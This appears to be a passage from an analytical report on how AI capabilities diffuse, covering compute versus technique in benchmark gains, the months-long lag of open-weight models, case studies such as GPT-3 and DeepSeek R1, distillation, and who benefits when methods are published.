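On the left, *y* is the fraction of questions a model gets right, so *y* ÷ (1 − *y*) is its odds of a right answer. The natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) suits test scores because it accounts for the difficulty of gaining another point near the top. On the right, β₀ is a constant and *c* is training compute, estimated with the usual rule of six times parameters times tokens. The coefficient β is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. The term δ is the same for every model released in the same period (there are three periods), so it represents progress shared by the whole field. The term ν is the same for every model from one developer and represents company-specific technique. The remainder, ε, is specific to one model and includes effects such as extra tuning for exams.

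Mertens and colleagues put β at 0.79, which means that ten times the computing multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by e^0.79, or 2.2. A model that answers half the questions correctly has odds of 1 to 1, so its odds would rise to 2.2 to 1, a score of about 69%.

Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, shared progress had the same effect as 7.5 times as much compute. Since log₁₀ 7.5 is 0.875, this adds 0.79 × 0.875 = 0.69 to the log-odds, which doubles the odds and raises a 50% score to about 67%. Meanwhile, the training compute of the best model in the data grew about 5,000-fold. This adds 0.79 × 3.7 = 2.9 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by more than 18 and raises a 50% score to about 95%.

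Mertens and colleagues conclude that computing explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier (77% for the best model of the first period and 88% for the best of the last). Computing matters less among ordinary models. Across all 809 models, it explained 32% of the differences in performance, while companies' own techniques explained about 18% and shared progress about 3%. Shared progress explains little because it raises every model in a period equally. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile used its computing 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

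They also split two changes in performance into their parts, measured in log-odds:

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring at least 15%: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Technique matters much more in the second comparison, where the major developers reached the same modest score with a fiftieth of the computing. But that figure probably overstates the saving. The estimate for Nvidia's Minitron 4B is 10^21.4 calculations, enough to train a model with four billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens, which is far too few to reach this score from scratch. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it with distillation, and the estimate seems to leave out the computing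 used to train the larger model.

### How far to trust the split

The 5,000-fold figure probably overstates the growth in training compute at the frontier. The comparison starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B because it had the best score in the data for the first period. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, about 26 times as many as Llama 2's. Starting from GPT-4, the growth is about 190-fold, which would raise a 50% score to about 86%. Computing would still contribute more than shared progress, but by a smaller margin.

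The end point is also uncertain because OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, and Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from a website that tracks AI models. When they repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute was still the largest factor. However, the contributions listed for the best models in that check don't add up to the stated total, so the table probably contains an error.

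The factor of 7.5 is also unstable. The same formula gives about 2 for the 122 models from major developers, and about 50 for the larger half of those models. In the main analysis, all of the shared gain appeared by the second period, and none in the third. Common methods may have stopped improving for a while, but the estimates are too imprecise to show this.

Even a precise figure would not measure the effect of papers. If most developers improved at the same time, the equation counts the improvement as shared, whether they learned from publications, leaks or new colleagues, or found the methods themselves. Scores would also rise together if more of the exam's questions got into training data. Open weights add to the shared improvement too, because many models in the sample are modified versions of someone else's. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models are built on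 211 base models. Conversely, the equation would count a published method as company technique if only one company had the staff to use it well.

Publication still matters, even though computing dominates. Nearly every model in the sample is a Transformer, and the extra computing would have improved performance much less without that published design. In the equation, the whole gain is assigned to computing because the sample has almost no models without the design for comparison.

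The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which use extra computing to work through a problem before they answer. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the biggest factor. The split may therefore be less accurate for 2026 than for 2023.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI measures diffusion more directly, by how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best models. It compares them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. In October 2025, it reported that open-weight models had lagged the best models by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it reported an average lag of four months since January 2026.

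For the newer figure, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then looked back for the most recent day on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open-weight model. Each day's lag is the time between the two dates, and the published figure is the average of these lags.

The size of the lag depends heavily on what "significantly" means. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That is higher than GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was already five months old. All these scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times with resampled test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of those calculations.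 If Epoch AI had required a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. Under the more lenient rule, the less precisely a model has been measured, the more easily it counts as having caught up.

The estimate is probably also too low because a developer may keep its best model private for months, and the index includes only models with enough public test results. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and an open-weight model matches it in October, the measured lag is three months but the real one is nine. OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model would not have counted at all. Open-weight developers also hold back finished models, which offsets some of the error, but they have less reason to wait.

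A later figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. A figure for a single date therefore depends on how recent the last big release was, so an average is more informative.

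The kind of test matters more than the date. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private so that developers can't train on the questions. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's approach to measure hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested hacking skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

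| Source | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to October 2025 | many public benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | many public benchmarks | 4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
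| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | hacking | 6–7 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to well-known tests. People who download such a model for unusual work may therefore find that it lags by more than the headline figure. The difference between the three-month and four-month lags is weak evidence that companies' growing secrecy has slowed anyone down, because the first is an average over almost three years and the second over only five months.

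For dangerous abilities, the lag is the time defenders have to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai also had strong abilities of this kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's figure for the lag, six to seven months, is similar.

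Five months is enough to repair many programs, but not to replace widely used cryptography. Cheap attack tools also make it riskier to publish repairs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 reverse-engineered published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

### Three models and their followers

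Lag figures don't show whether publication helped the followers. Individual cases can show a little more, because the original developers published different amounts.

| Model | What its developer had made public | Follower | Time to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | detailed paper, paid access | DeepMind's Gopher | 7 months |
| GPT-3 | the same | Meta's OPT-175B | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | results and an outline of the method | a small academic team | 7 months |
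| o1 | results, the general approach, paid access | DeepSeek's R1 | 4 months |

GPT-3 is the best-studied case. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarizes Ben Cottier's research on GPT-3 and eight similar models. In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training settings but withheld the weights and the training code. DeepMind had a better model by December. No one succeeded in deliberately copying GPT-3 until May 2022, when Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B.

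The main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was computing, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train very large models. Cottier estimates that the computing for GPT-3 cost about $49 million, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent about $6 million on computing for its copy two years later. Newer chips explain part of the drop. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, also tried to copy GPT-3 but managed only a much smaller model, even though a cloud company lent it the hardware for free. Data and ideas were not serious obstacles, mostly because data were cheap by comparison and the ideas were public.

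DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2's results in late 2020 but didn't publish the full method until the following July. Within those seven months, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A university group could do this partly because AlphaFold 2 needed far less computing power than GPT-3. The companies that later rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from its published description were about as fast.

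OpenAI published least about o1, its first reasoning model, which it released in preview on 12 September 2024. It said that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better when it spent longer reasoning, but it did not publish the detailed training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, which is also the lag Raschka gives for R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

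Copying therefore took longest for the best-documented model and was fastest for the least-documented one. DeepSeek caught up quickly despite the secrecy because it already had a strong base model and the reasoning training added little to the cost, so it could test ideas quickly and cheaply. Anyone copying GPT-3, by contrast, had to pay for the whole model. By 2024 there were also more capable companies, and the rewards for catching up had grown.

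People also chose to study these cases because someone succeeded in copying the method. Methods that nobody managed to copy are much harder to notice, especially if the company never announced them. The cases show that a determined follower can sometimes catch up within months without a full paper, but not how often this happens.

### How methods and abilities travel

Readers of a paper can skip some experiments. For a model like GPT-3, Cottier estimates that knowing all the training settings saves about 8% of the computing needed to copy it, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%. Published training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months but Meta only about two weeks, because Meta had more experienced engineers. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, informed by interviews with people who trained such models.

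Code and tools from a third company can also help developers reproduce a secret model. Nvidia released Megatron-LM, software for training very large language models, and Meta, EleutherAI and several others used it to build models like GPT-3. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* describes this as part of a "diffusion cascade", in which other developers publish the missing pieces of a secret model one by one. A company that hides its own method can't prevent this, because it doesn't control what its competitors release.

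Knowing that something works can matter more than having instructions for it. Cottier thinks that GPT-3 surprised the field mainly by showing how much a language model gained from size, and that knowing about it sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by about six months (plausibly 1 to 18). Interest in GPT-3 grew most after the paper had come out, when people posted examples of what it could do. If demonstrations are enough to set off a race, any company that sells a new ability also gives competitors the most useful fact about it, which is that it works.

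Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues at DeepMind had started scaling up language models soon after he joined, but that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push". The GPT-3 paper therefore doesn't wholly explain DeepMind's Gopher model, and Irving's arrival may not either, since DeepMind had its own reasons to try. Researchers' moves leave few traces in performance data, so nobody has a good estimate of how much they contribute to the spread of capabilities.

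Open weights let other people use a model's capabilities at very little cost. In 2022 Rethink Priorities estimated that running BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3, for a day would cost $240 in computing and produce 150 million words. Training such a model cost millions of dollars. Open weights also let small developers build on a large company's work, as many in Mertens and colleagues' sample did. They help less with training the next model, because they don't show which experiments failed.

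Capabilities can spread without publication through distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did this with Claude, and calculates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens. That is far more than the roughly 4 billion that were enough to distill R1 into smaller models.

DeepSeek's own experiments show what gets lost. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs and tested them on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

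| Model | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of the mathematical ability but scored little better on the science questions than the 25% expected from guessing. A narrow skill seems to fit into a small model more easily than broad knowledge does. Distillation can't replace a developer's own reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. A closed developer can limit distillation by hiding the model's reasoning, watching for suspicious accounts or keeping its best model private. These measures are separate from decisions about publishing papers.

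An embargo affects only the slowest of these routes. OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months, and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by about nine. Rethink Priorities thinks both delays probably slowed diffusion but doesn't estimate by how much. In 2020 few people outside OpenAI expected a model like GPT-3, so delaying the paper held back surprising news. By 2026 many companies were watching every release. An open-weight developer three or four months behind the frontier can't have been waiting for papers that appear after six months.

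### Why copying doesn't close a tenfold gap

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. In an Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho asks whether companies with less computing can compensate by using it more efficiently. By Ho's test, a technique narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one. If both become three times as efficient, the gap stays the same.

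Ho thinks inventing better methods doesn't pass the test. Companies need a lot of computing to find out whether a new method still works at large scale, and the richest can also pay the most for researchers. Most of the notable advances in language models, including reasoning models, have come from companies with plenty of computing. A shortage of computing does push small companies to try risky ways of using less of it, and DeepSeek has found some good ones.

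Copying is not a much better way for a poorer company to catch up, because the richer company can also read the poorer one's papers and hire its staff. Open weights make this even easier. Copying also takes time. If a follower understood a new method the day it appeared but needed three months to train a model with it, the leader would have moved on by then. In practice, followers must also work out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still need to do their own research despite what they learn from others.

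Only distillation clearly favors the follower, because the leader has no stronger public model to learn from. Ho guesses that it makes a follower's computing several times as effective across a broad range of tasks, which would narrow a tenfold computing gap but not close it. Ho describes the evidence as patchy. It comes from a few models and mixes savings in data with savings in model size.

This is consistent with a lag of only four months, because a follower can stay permanently behind and still be close in time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, according to Epoch AI, roughly a tenth of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 appeared almost six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, a little below GPT-5's 150.0. By then OpenAI had reached 153.7 with GPT-5.2. With roughly a tenth of the computing, Moonshot could nearly match what the leaders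 had done half a year earlier, but it couldn't pass them.

Ho's argument would fail if a company with little computing power made a very large discovery and kept it secret. The argument would also matter less if the gap shrank, for example because China produced more of its own chips. Ho thinks the gap could just as well widen in the next few years, since American companies are building enormous data centers and can use their best models to speed up their own research.

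### Who gains from a published method when computing is scarce

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of computing and a university group has one. Someone publishes a method that makes all computing 7.5 times as effective. The company still has 1,000 times as much as the group, so the race to build the most capable model hardly changes. But the group can now build a model that used to need five units.

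The example fits what Mertens and colleagues found, which is that technique explained little at the frontier and much more among small models. Universities, which have a small share of the computing, benefit mainly by getting older capabilities cheaply, as do small businesses and criminals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding that models that fit on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier in a year or less, though people who want that performance usually need a model's weights more than the paper describing it.

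Some methods widen the gap between developers because they improve efficiency more for those with more computing. Ho counts the Transformer among them. If the method in the example made the company's computing ten times as effective and the group's only twice as effective, publication would widen the gap from 1,000-fold to 5,000-fold, even though both would be better off.

A published frontier method most benefits companies that have enough computing to use it immediately and had not yet found it themselves. There are few such companies, and most are probably American, because Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's new AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Keeping methods secret therefore deprives most other people of relatively little, since they couldn't afford to use them at full scale.
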